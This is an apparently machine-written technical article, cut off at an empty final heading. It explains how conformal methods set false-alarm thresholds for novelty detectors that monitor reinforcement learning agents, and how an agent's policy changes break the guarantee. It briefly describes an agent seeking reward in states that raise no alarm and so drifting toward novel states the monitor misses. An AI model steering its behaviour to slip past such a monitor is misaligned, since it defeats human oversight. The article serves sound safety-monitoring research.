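# Setting novelty thresholds with conformal methods when an agent's own behaviour shifts its data

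## Novelty scores, false alarms and the conformal guarantee

A novelty detector compares a system's current observations with data from conditions its designers know, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can set the threshold for this alarm. The user picks a tolerable rate of false alarms, say 5%, and the method uses past data to compute a threshold that keeps to it. The method does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution, only that old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This condition may not hold for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward, because their actions determine much of what they later observe.

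*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where an agent could use such a detector. An engineer, Alice, builds a robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and uses its output in a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Then Rob comes across lava, which was not in the perception system's training data. The system's classification is meaningless and the resulting reward is arbitrary, so Rob may drive straight in. Alice's function is a designed reward, meaning one that a designer wrote with particular conditions in mind and that may mislead outside them.

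The same paper simulates the story. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps contain 5% lava. In the harder version, Rob receives 50 raw sensor numbers per map cell instead of a terrain label, and the designed reward can be written as +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with no entry for lava. Rob treats the designed reward as evidence about what Alice wanted, works out which other reward functions would have produced similar behaviour on lava-free maps, and plans for the worst of a sample of them, without using an alarm. This keeps Rob away from lava in most runs, but also from unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions would be key to further progress.

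An alarm is a simpler way to handle the same problem. Before Rob acts on the designed reward, a detector checks whether the current state looks unlike the ones Alice had in mind, and if so Rob stops or asks her. How well this works depends on the threshold for raising the alarm. If Rob asks about every odd patch of grass, Alice will soon stop answering. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) lists alert fatigue and lost trust as consequences of frequent false alarms. But if Rob hardly ever asks, it may walk into the lava.

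### The agent and its detector

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, and a policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. If Alice lets Rob follow one policy for many episodes and counts how often each state occurs, the frequencies form that policy's visitation distribution. This distribution can differ greatly from the make-up of the map. On a map that is 70% dirt, a robot that steers around lawns might spend 95% of its time on dirt. A new policy that cuts corners would bring it onto grass far more often, even though the map is the same.

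The detector measures novelty relative to the reference conditions, which here are the states for which Alice trusts her designed reward. A novelty score is a number that the detector computes for a state, a transition between states or a whole episode. The score is higher when the input is less like the training data. It could be the distance to the nearest training example, or the error a neural network makes when it compresses and reconstructs a camera image. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

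A novelty alarm can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it flags something that belongs to the reference conditions, and a miss occurs when it fails to flag a novel state. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Alice cannot easily measure misses, because she has plenty of data on grass and dirt but none on lava, which she did not know she would need. She can measure false alarms, and conformal methods control their rate.

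For this she needs a calibration set, which is data from the reference conditions that she did not use to train the score. A model usually fits its training examples better than new ones, so if she reused the training data, ordinary new dirt would score higher than the old dirt and set off too many alarms.

### Exchangeable data

The method requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. For example, if a bag holds two black marbles and one red one, and all three are drawn at random without replacement, the red marble comes first, second or third with probability one third each, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because once the red marble is out the rest must be black. Independent draws from a single fixed source are also exchangeable, and this is the case people usually have in mind.

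Now suppose Rob records its battery level every ten minutes during an episode and gets 90%, 80% and 70%. The readings always fall and never occur in the reverse order, so they are not exchangeable. Order matters to some extent in most of what an agent records within an episode, because each state depends on the one before.

Whole episodes can be exchangeable even when the moments within them are not. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) relies on this to monitor a two-armed robot. It smooths the score over time, takes the maximum from each run, and calibrates on the maxima from normal runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), also on robot monitoring, uses held-out successful runs to fit a threshold that varies over the course of a run, which bounds the chance that a new successful run triggers a false alarm. When it applies the threshold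 to tasks outside the calibration set, it claims only approximate exchangeability, based on the observation that scores on successful runs followed similar curves in old and new tasks.

The number of false alarms a user sees depends on whether the false-alarm rate applies to each state or to each episode. A 5% rate per state produces an average of five false alarms in an episode of 100 familiar states, whereas with a 5% rate per episode, 95% of familiar episodes raise none.

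### The conformal p-value and the rank argument

Suppose Alice has n calibration scores and Rob's detector produces one new score. The conformal p-value is the share of all n + 1 scores, the new one included, that are at least as large as the new one:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few states in the calibration set looked as strange as the new one. Alice picks a false-alarm rate α that she will tolerate, such as 0.05, and the detector raises an alarm when p ≤ α. If the n old states and the new one are exchangeable, the probability of an alarm is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves this in several ways, the shortest of which uses ranks.

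1. Alice trained the score on other data, so during calibration it is a fixed function. Applying one fixed function to each of n + 1 exchangeable states gives n + 1 exchangeable scores.
2. Write the scores on cards. Exchangeability makes every order of the cards equally likely, whatever numbers they carry. The new score is therefore as likely to be the largest as the second largest or the smallest, with probability 1/(n + 1) for each rank.
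3. If no two scores are equal, p is the new score's rank, counted from the top, divided by n + 1. An alarm sounds when that rank is at most k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.
4. The probability of a rank between 1 and k is k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

Ties between scores can make alarms rarer, but they can't raise the probability of an alarm above α. Among the n + 1 scores, at most k can have k or fewer scores at or above them, counting themselves. The lowest score in that group has the whole group at or above it, so the group can't have more than k members.

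With 19 calibration scores and α = 0.05, k is 1, and the alarm sounds when the new score exceeds all 19. A familiar state's score is the largest of the twenty with probability 1/20. The rule therefore sets a threshold, which here is the largest calibration score and in general is a calibration score chosen by rank. Without the added 1 in the formula, ten calibration scores would permit an alarm at the 5% level whenever the new score exceeded all ten, which happens by chance one time in eleven, or about 9%.

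The guarantee fails if, for example, dust settling on Rob's camera makes every score slightly higher than the last. The newest score is then always the largest, so p is always 1/(n + 1). With 19 or more calibration scores, the alarm sounds at every state, even if Rob never leaves an ordinary dirt path.

### Vocabulary and origins

Most of the literature is about prediction, where the output is a set of answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes this set as every candidate value for which a test does not reject exchangeability with the past data. If the candidates are states instead of answers, the set consists of the states that raise no alarm.

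| Term in the literature | Meaning for a novelty detector |
|---|---|
| Inlier, outlier | State from the reference conditions, novel state |
| Conformal or nonconformity score | Novelty score |
| Prediction set | The values that raise no alarm |
| Coverage | Probability that a new score falls at or below the threshold |
| Miscoverage, false positive, type I error | False alarm |
| Power | Probability of an alarm on a novel state |

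Some authors turn the score around so that small values signal an outlier, and then the inequality in the p-value turns around too.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues created conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the earliest versions to papers from 1998 and 1999, and the first book on the subject, by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, appeared in 2005. *Conformal prediction for distribution-independent anomaly detection in streaming vessel data* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2010) was an early use of the method to detect anomalies, in data from ships. *Conformal Anomaly Detection for Functional Data with Elastic Distance Metrics* (2025) credits Laxhammar with the general method of conformal anomaly detection (2014), and Laxhammar and Falkman with its inductive form (2015). In the inductive form, as in Alice's case, the score is ready before calibration begins.

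### What the guarantee covers

The rank argument does not depend on the quality of the score or the distribution of the data, so the bound on false alarms holds even for a useless score and even with few calibration points. This generality is the method's main attraction, but it also explains why the guarantee leaves so many questions unanswered.

The most obvious gap in the conformal guarantee is that it doesn't limit misses. If the novelty score were a random number unrelated to the state, the false-alarm rate would still be at most 5%, but the detector would miss at least 95% of the lava. The calibration set contains no lava, so it cannot constrain the scores that lava will get. Whether the detector flags lava therefore depends on the choice of score, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the most important decision in applying the method.

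The share of alarms that are false also differs from α. Suppose Rob visits 1,000 cells in the proportions of the test maps, so that 50 are lava and 950 are familiar. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the familiar cells produce about 47 alarms. Even if the detector catches every lava cell, nearly half of Alice's calls are false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) treats the expected share of false alarms among all alarms as a separate quantity, the false discovery rate. Controlling it requires a further procedure applied to the p-values.

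The 5% is also an average over calibration sets. Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal, because the probability runs over everything random, including which calibration data Alice happened to collect. A conditional guarantee would hold with some of that fixed. Alice has only one calibration set. If her 19 scores are independent, the probability that all of them fall within the lowest 90% of familiar scores is 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. Her threshold is then too low, and her false-alarm rate will exceed 10% for as long as she keeps it. Other engineers have rates below 5%, which keeps the average at 5%. Bates and colleagues find in experiments that the ordinary p-values can be systematically wrong for a large fraction of users with "unlucky" calibration sets. They construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen proportion of users, though these sometimes lead to more misses. A larger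 calibration set also helps if the data are independent, but exchangeability alone does not ensure that it will.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between kinds of state. Suppose 30% of the familiar states Rob visits are grass and the rest are dirt. If the detector never sounds on dirt but sounds on one in six visits to grass, the overall rate is still 5%. When the kinds are few and known in advance, Alice can compute a separate threshold from the calibration scores of each, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds for each kind. It can't be extended in the same way to every individual state. For prediction problems with continuously varying inputs, Tibshirani and colleagues derive from classical testing theory that no method valid for all distributions can guarantee coverage at each input, unless it returns sets too large to be useful. When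 the score depends only on the state, the limit is clear even without the theorem, because once the threshold is fixed, a given patch of gravelly path triggers the alarm on every visit or on none. The 5% is a share of visits to familiar states, and all the false alarms occur in the familiar states with the highest novelty scores.

Finally, the guarantee no longer holds when old and new data are not exchangeable. Laxhammar and Falkman caution that accurate detection may require a fairly large training set that represents all possible normal behaviour, which some applications lack at the outset. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists changes in the environment, operators' habits, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons a guarantee from the calibration data does not strictly carry over to deployment. A learning agent adds another cause, because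 each policy change can alter how often it visits the states that trigger false alarms.

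## Setting the threshold while the policy stays fixed

As long as Rob follows one policy and its surroundings do not change, later familiar episodes are exchangeable with earlier ones, and Alice can compute a threshold that holds false alarms to her chosen rate. The arithmetic is short, but it is harder to decide what counts as one data point and to make sure the calibration data contain nothing novel.

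### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy and the score. Rob stops learning, and Alice stops training the detector. If Rob sometimes tries a random action, it goes on doing so at the same rate.
2. Collect fresh calibration data. Rob runs under the frozen policy in conditions for which Alice trusts her designed reward, and she computes n novelty scores from data that played no part in training the score. The alarm stays off, since it would otherwise cut short the episodes with the highest scores.
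3. Choose the false-alarm rate α before looking at the scores.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a new score is above the threshold.

Angelopoulos and colleagues call this method split conformal prediction, because it splits the familiar data into one part for training and another for calibration.

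Suppose for now that each score comes from a separate episode. With n = 199 and α = 0.05, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th smallest score and nine calibration scores lie above it. By the rank argument, a new familiar score exceeds the threshold with probability 10/200, or 5%. (Here k counts from the lowest score, whereas that argument counted from the highest.)

If Alice has too few calibration scores, k is larger than n and the kth score does not exist. For example, n = 15 and α = 0.05 give k = 16. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is then infinity, so the detector never raises an alarm. For k to be at most n, she needs at least 1/α − 1 scores, which is 19 for a rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

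### How far one calibration set can stray

The 5% rate is an average over calibration sets. If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, Alice can work out how far the rate for her own set is likely to be from that average.

Each calibration score has some share of all familiar scores above it, and these n shares behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share above the threshold is Alice's realised false-alarm rate. It is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest of the n shares, so it follows a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution, whose mean is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). For n = 199 and k = 190 this is Beta(10, 190), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The realised rate is above 5% for 46% of calibration sets and above 7% for about one in ten.

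*Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applies this result to a self-driving car that has to avoid a pedestrian. Several neural networks predict where the pedestrian will walk, and the novelty score measures how far their predictions spread. When the score is above the threshold, the car ignores the predictions and keeps clear of every place the pedestrian could reach at top speed. The researchers calibrated for a false-alarm rate of 4% and got 4.4% with their calibration set. Their theorem gives Beta(N + 1 − K, K) as the distribution of coverage, but when the threshold is the K-th smallest score, this is the distribution of the false-alarm rate.

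Alice may want her own rate to be at most α with high probability, say 1 − δ, and for this she needs a stricter k. Her rate exceeds α when the threshold falls short of the top α share of familiar scores. That happens when n − k or fewer of her calibration scores land in the top share, and each lands there with probability α. So she takes the smallest k for which

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − k) ≤ δ

With n = 199, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the chance that five or fewer scores land in the top 5% is 6.4%, while for six or fewer it is 12.7%. She can therefore leave only five scores above the threshold, which makes k = 194. Her average false-alarm rate falls to 3%, and she pays for the extra confidence with more misses. More data reduce this price:

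| Calibration scores | k for an average rate of 5% | Standard deviation of the realised rate | k for a rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence | Average rate at the stricter k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | none | – |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 98 | 2% |
| 199 | 190 | 1.5 points | 194 | 3% |
| 999 | 950 | 0.7 points | 959 | 4.1% |

With 19 scores, Alice can't be 90% confident that her threshold is high enough, even if she sets it at the highest score. She needs at least 45 scores, because the chance that none of n scores lands in the top 5% is 0.95^n, which first drops below 10% at n = 45.

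The binomial rule covers one value of α that Alice fixed in advance. If she compares several thresholds on the calibration data before picking one, she needs a bound that holds for all of them at once. The stricter p-values of Bates and colleagues have this property, and the same mathematics gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

### States or episodes

Alice cannot simply pool the states within an episode, because they are not exchangeable. Two hundred states from one episode are enough to compute a threshold, but they may reflect only one garden on one afternoon.

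One way around this is to draw one state at random from each episode, as Contreras and colleagues do with their pedestrian trajectories. They argue that the resulting points are independent and therefore exchangeable, but they train the networks on the remaining points of the same trajectories, which weakens the argument. The training data include what each calibration pedestrian did a moment earlier and later, but nothing about a new pedestrian. The calibration scores may therefore be lower than those for new pedestrians, which would make the threshold too low.

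Drawing one calibration state per episode, from episodes the score was not trained on, limits the average share of steps in a familiar episode that raise an alarm. Alice may care more about how many episodes Rob interrupts. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, of familiar 200-step episodes would have at least one. In practice false alarms tend to cluster, so fewer episodes have any, but she can't work out how many from the per-step rate alone.

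She could lower the per-step rate until the total is acceptable. At 0.025% per step, the chance of any false alarm in 200 steps is at most 200 × 0.025% = 5%, however the steps depend on one another. But a rate of 0.025% requires at least 3,999 calibration scores, and therefore at least that many episodes if each contributes one state.

Scoring each episode by its maximum, as the monitor for the two-armed robot does, takes far fewer episodes. Alice uses the maxima of her calibration episodes as her n scores and applies the same formula. At most 5% of new familiar episodes will then contain a score above the threshold. Nineteen calibration episodes are enough for this. Rob can make the comparison during an episode, because the maximum exceeds the threshold as soon as one state's score does. Until then the episode runs just as it would without a detector, so the 5% limit holds even if Rob stops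 at its first alarm.

The method still wastes data. From 199 episodes of 200 steps each, Alice computes 39,800 scores and keeps 199. It also has less statistical power, so it will miss more novel states. If steps were independent, a threshold that 5% of familiar episodes exceed would sit at about the 99.97th percentile of single states. A patch of lava that scored higher than 99.9% of familiar states would not set off the alarm.

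The loss is worse when some parts of an episode are noisier than others. If the camera shakes each time Rob sets off, the highest score in most episodes will come from the first few seconds, and the score for an unfamiliar object on a smooth stretch later can stay below the threshold. Alice can reduce the problem by standardising the scores before she takes the maximum. She estimates the mean and spread of the score at each time step from a separate set of episodes, then subtracts that step's mean from every score and divides by its spread. She should also keep episode length the same. Longer episodes have more chances to produce a high score, so a threshold from ten-minute runs will cause too many alarms in one-hour runs.

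### Several alarms from one calibration set

Alice normally calibrates once and then uses the threshold for months. Each new familiar episode has a 5% chance of a false alarm, averaged over calibration sets, but all the episodes are compared with the same threshold, which depends on the episodes she happened to calibrate on. Over 1,000 familiar episodes she should expect 50 false alarms. If the realised rate were exactly 5%, the standard deviation of that count would be about 7. With a threshold from 199 calibration episodes it is about 17, because a threshold that is slightly too low raises the false alarm rate for all 1,000 episodes.

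Bates and colleagues show that for any two familiar points tested against the same n calibration scores, the p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.5% for n = 199. Even a correlation this small can add up over many points. Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to judge whether a batch contains any novel point, assumes that the p-values are independent. When the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, the test wrongly reports a novelty 20.5% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. The error rate approaches 50% as the batch grows further. Adjusting the test's critical value corrects this.

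The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, is more robust. To keep that rate at or below q, Alice sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q × i/m, and flags the points with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds even though sharing a calibration set makes the p-values dependent.

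A small calibration set can keep the procedure from flagging anything, because with n calibration scores no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Suppose Alice reviews a log with one state from each of 1,000 episodes and sets q to 10%. Fifty of the states are lava, and all of them score above every one of her 199 calibration scores, so each gets the smallest possible p-value, 0.005. About five of the 950 familiar states will also get that p-value by chance. The procedure flags all 55 or so, and about 9% of them are false alarms. If the log had only 30 lava states, about 35 states would share the lowest p-value. The procedure needs at least 50 at that value, so it would usually flag nothing. With 1,999 calibration scores, it would flag all 30 lava states and about three familiar ones.

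The procedure needs all the p-values before it flags anything, so it suits a review of logs better than a robot that has to decide immediately, such as one about to step into lava. It also controls only the average share of false alarms across batches. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, point out that the share in a particular batch can be much higher, and that the guarantee no longer holds if the user changes q after seeing the results.

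Song and colleagues solve this by simulation. When there are no ties, the joint distribution of familiar p-values depends only on the number of calibration and test points, so they can simulate it by ranking random numbers, without using the data. From many simulations they construct a curve that has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of lying above the share of familiar p-values below each threshold, for all thresholds at once. This limits the number of false alarms at any threshold, so Alice can pick one after seeing how many alarms each gives.

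Using several scores for the same state raises a similar problem. If Rob had separate detectors for camera images, wheel slip and battery drain, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance that at least one gave a false alarm could approach 15%. In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) convert the scores that neural networks give an image to a common scale and merge them into one number. Their formula treats the scores as independent, though they do not expect this to be true. If Alice fixed the merging rule on separate data and then calibrated the merged score, a poor rule would not raise her false-alarm rate, but it would make her less likely to detect novel states.

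### Novel states in the calibration data

The procedure assumes that every calibration score comes from the reference conditions. Suppose, however, that Rob crossed some lava during the calibration runs and nobody noticed. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out what this does to the threshold. Let the calibration set contain n₀ familiar points and n₁ novel ones, and let F be the expected share of the novel ones that score at or below the threshold. If the familiar points are independent, then

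false-alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F)

If novel states mostly score high, F is small and the bound drops below α. The threshold is then too lax, so it gives fewer false alarms than Alice allowed for but misses more novel states. Suppose the ten highest of her 199 scores come from lava. The threshold, which is the 190th smallest score, is then the lowest lava score, and the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If the 20 highest scores come from lava, the threshold lies in the middle of the lava scores, and new lava that scores like the old passes without an alarm 52% of the time.

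The threshold becomes too strict if F is greater than 1 − α, which means that novel states score lower than familiar ones. This could happen with a score based on reconstruction error if the camera sometimes failed and returned black images, which are easy to reconstruct. But F cannot exceed 1, so the false-alarm rate cannot exceed α × (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)). Ten black images among 199 would raise it from 5% to about 5.3%. A few percent of contamination therefore adds few false alarms even in the worst case, but it can ruin detection. In experiments on nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues consistently found thresholds that were too lax.

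Some of the highest calibration scores will belong to ordinary states, so deleting them all as novel raises the false-alarm rate. If Alice's 199 scores were clean and she deleted the top ten, the formula would select the 181st smallest, and her false-alarm rate would be 9.5%. Bashari and colleagues recommend that a person inspect as many of the highest scores as the budget allows (50, in their example) and remove only the ones that are novel. In their experiments, this recovered much of the lost power, especially when the target false-alarm rate was low and there were few outliers.

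### Applications to trained agents

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrate a detector inside a safety filter, a program that checks a robot's proposed actions and replaces those that could lead to failure. The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions from camera images. It can be badly wrong outside its training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area absent from the model's training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump back to safety. To catch such errors, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state and score each transition's novelty by how much the predictions disagree. The filter treats any transition that scores above the threshold as a failure to avoid.

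The method assumes that whole trajectories are independent draws from the same distribution as the world model's training data. Each trajectory's score is a high quantile of its transition scores, and the conformal formula sets the threshold from these trajectory scores. If the quantile is the 95th percentile and α is 10%, at least 90% of new familiar trajectories will have no more than 5% of their transitions above the threshold. A high quantile is less sensitive to a single noisy prediction than the maximum, but it still allows up to ten alarms in an ordinary run of 200 steps, so it wouldn't suit a robot that stops at its first alarm.

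In the test with the simulated car, the data consisted of 1,000 trajectories that never entered the failure region. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share to 96% but reduced the share of safe states it recognised to 85%. The calibrated value worked well in this case, although the guarantee applies only to familiar transitions.

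In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter based only on the failures in its data, and in 20% when the filter also avoided novel transitions. But the last filter replaced about 38% of the arm's actions, and the data for the world model came from the arm acting without a filter, so the filtered runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee for the detection component but not for the filter as a whole.

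Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) calibrate on single steps in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They train five neural networks to reconstruct the agent's next state from its current one, and use the reconstruction error as the novelty score. They then run the trained agent for M steps under its fixed policy and pool all 5 × M errors into one calibration set. A new transition raises an alarm if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold. The researchers assume that the pooled errors are numerous enough and representative of training. A conformal guarantee would require the pooled errors to be exchangeable with new ones, but consecutive steps depend on each other, and the five errors for each step all measure the same transition.

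They also claim to guarantee the rate of correct detections, which calibration on familiar data alone cannot do. For a detection rate of 95%, they set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the familiar errors, so about 95% of familiar errors are also above it. For a single network, the claim would follow if errors on novel transitions were never systematically smaller than on familiar ones, but the calibration data can't confirm this. Requiring all five errors to be high reduces false alarms but can also reduce correct detections.

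Prashant and colleagues tested their detector on 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments. Half the episodes were unaltered, and the rest had disturbed actions or changed physics, such as different gravity. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random novel case gets a higher score than a random familiar one. The detector's overall AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 and was higher than the best rival's in every environment, though by only 0.01 in one. AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so these results show that the score is useful but don't test the threshold that calibration produced.

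In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) report how calibrated thresholds perform on familiar data. They trained ten policies in each of six simulated environments and froze them before fitting any detector. For each policy, they collected separate sets of clean episodes: 30 to fit the detectors, 20 to estimate the normal score at each time step, 20 to set the threshold and 20 for testing. They compared fifteen detectors, including their own, ACTI. It uses one model to predict the next state and another to recover the previous one, and looks for unusual differences in how well the two models fit.

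The researchers set the threshold at the plain 95th percentile of the clean calibration scores. They claimed no conformal guarantee and did not assume that steps were exchangeable. Clean episodes from one policy were comparable with each other because the policy was frozen and each set used different random seeds. The statistical analysis counted each policy as a single observation. On clean test episodes, fourteen of the fifteen detectors raised alarms at between 4.7% and 5.1% of steps on average, close to the intended 5%. This is good evidence that calibration carries over to new episodes when the policy does not change. However, because the rate is per step, a clean full-length episode of 500 or 1,000 steps would contain 25 or 50 alarms on average.

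The remaining detector, DEXTER+C, accumulates evidence over time, and Mittag and colleagues calibrated it on the maximum score from each clean episode. With only 20 episodes, the choice between a plain percentile and the conformal formula matters. The usual 95th percentile of 20 scores is close to the second highest, which another familiar episode exceeds with probability 2/21, or almost 10%. The conformal formula gives k = 20, which sets the threshold at the highest score and lowers that probability to 1/21, or about 5%.

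The study also shows that time within an episode can easily distort a test. Detector scores often drift upwards during a clean episode, for instance because the agent's movements become harder to predict near the end. If a fault starts a third of the way through and a researcher compares scores before and after, the drift alone can look like detection. Mittag and colleagues instead compared each score after the fault with a time-matched negative, the score at the same step of a fault-free episode with the same random seed. In an earlier study by the same researchers, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 (chance is 0.5) under this comparison. When they marked a fictitious fault in entirely clean episodes, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI, appeared to detect it.

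Drift affects the threshold too, because using a single value for all steps concentrates false alarms in the part of the episode where scores are highest. When ACTI's scores were measured against the normal value for each time step rather than one overall value, its time-matched AUC rose by 0.009 and the first alarm after a fault came about 16 steps earlier. ACTI had the best average AUC of the fifteen, at 0.958, although a simpler version that only predicted forwards did about as well and raised the alarm sooner. But a threshold low enough for ACTI to flag 95% of the steps after a fault would also flag 12.8% of clean steps, more than twice the rate the researchers had calibrated for.

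## How the agent's own behaviour invalidates the threshold

A threshold calibrated on one policy's episodes has no guarantee for another policy. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), for example, limits false alarms only for new successful runs from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and that distribution depends on the policy.

Rob's data can depart from the calibration distribution in four ways. Alice may install a new policy, which changes the states Rob visits. Rob may keep learning, so its later data depend on its earlier data. It may stop or turn back when the alarm sounds, which makes the data depend on the threshold. Or it may seek reward among states that raise no alarm, which draws it towards novel states that the detector misses.

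### A new policy in an unchanged world

In this example, Rob now works in a building with a long corridor and one side room. The room is cluttered, so scores there are often high. Alice trusts her designed reward in both places, so for now every alarm is false. She calibrated the threshold under the old policy for a false-alarm rate of 5% per visit. She then installs a new policy that sends Rob into the room much more often.

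| | Share of scores above the threshold | Visits, old policy | Visits, new policy | False alarms, old policy | False alarms, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2% | 90% | 40% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Side room | 32% | 10% | 60% | 3.2% | 19.2% |
| Total | | | | 5% | 20% |

The false-alarm rate has quadrupled, although the building, the detector and the threshold have not changed. The rate is an average over visits, so the policy determines how much each place counts. A policy that kept Rob out of the room would have lowered the rate to 2%. That would satisfy the guarantee, but the threshold would be higher than necessary, so the detector would miss more novel states.

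Alice can recognise this kind of shift by grouping her logs by place. The alarm rate within each place stays the same, at 2% or 32% depending on the place, while the share of visits each place gets changes sharply on the day of the update. A dirty camera would change the alarm rates within each place but not the share of visits. If she had set a separate threshold for each place, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the overall rate would have stayed at 5% for any mix of visits.

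The diagnosis is harder when the new policy also changes what Rob sees within a place. A faster robot takes blurrier pictures, and people in the corridor may jump out of its way. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car among pedestrians who react to it, and notes that every policy update violates exchangeability. Then the rates within each place can change too, and separate thresholds no longer solve the problem.

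### How far the rate can rise

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. It limits how much harm a policy change can do. If Alice calibrates on independent data from the old distribution P, and new data come from a distribution Q, then

new false-alarm rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, state the same result in terms of coverage. The proof has three steps.

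1. Fix the calibration set, and with it the threshold. "The score is above the threshold" is now a definite event, A.
2. By the definition of the distance, Q(A) is at most P(A) + TV(P, Q).
3. Average over calibration sets. The conformal guarantee keeps the average of P(A) at or below α, so the average of Q(A) is at most α + TV(P, Q).

In the building, the corridor's share of visits falls by 50 percentage points and the room's rises by 50, so the distance is 0.5. The bound is 55%, but the actual rate is 20%. The actual rise is the share of visits that moved multiplied by the difference in alarm rates between the two places, or 0.5 × (32% − 2%) = 15 points. The bound is higher because it covers a worse case, in which half the visits move from spots that never set off the alarm to a new spot that always does. The rate would then be exactly 55%, so Alice can't lower the bound without knowing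 more than the distance.

This makes the bound useful only for very small changes. To be sure of a rate no higher than 6%, Alice would need a distance of at most 0.01.

### How small changes add up

Alice can miss a large change in where Rob goes if she compares the old and new policies' action probabilities one state at a time. Suppose Rob takes 100 steps along a corridor and can turn into a side room at each step. The old policy turns with probability 0.1% and the new one with probability 1%, a difference of less than one percentage point. The share of episodes in which Rob enters a side room rises from 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

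There is a general limit on this build-up. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Now picture two copies of Rob, one on each policy, that start in the same state and face the same chance events. While they have behaved identically they are in the same state, and it is possible to match their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. After T steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. The distance between the two distributions of whole episodes cannot exceed the probability that the copies have parted:

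distance ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

For the 100-step corridor, ε is 0.009 and the limit is about 0.60. The true distance is at least 0.54, because the share of episodes that enter a room rises by that much. The true distance is therefore close to the limit, and the build-up is not just an artefact of a conservative limit. With ε = 1% and 200 steps, the limit is 0.87 and the bound on false alarms per episode is 92%, which is almost useless to Alice. To keep the bound within five percentage points of α over 200 steps, she would need ε to be at most about 0.025%.

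Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues face another form of the same difficulty. They bound how far a change in the car's plan can shift a pedestrian's path, and the constant in their bound depends on the length of the episode.

### An agent that keeps learning

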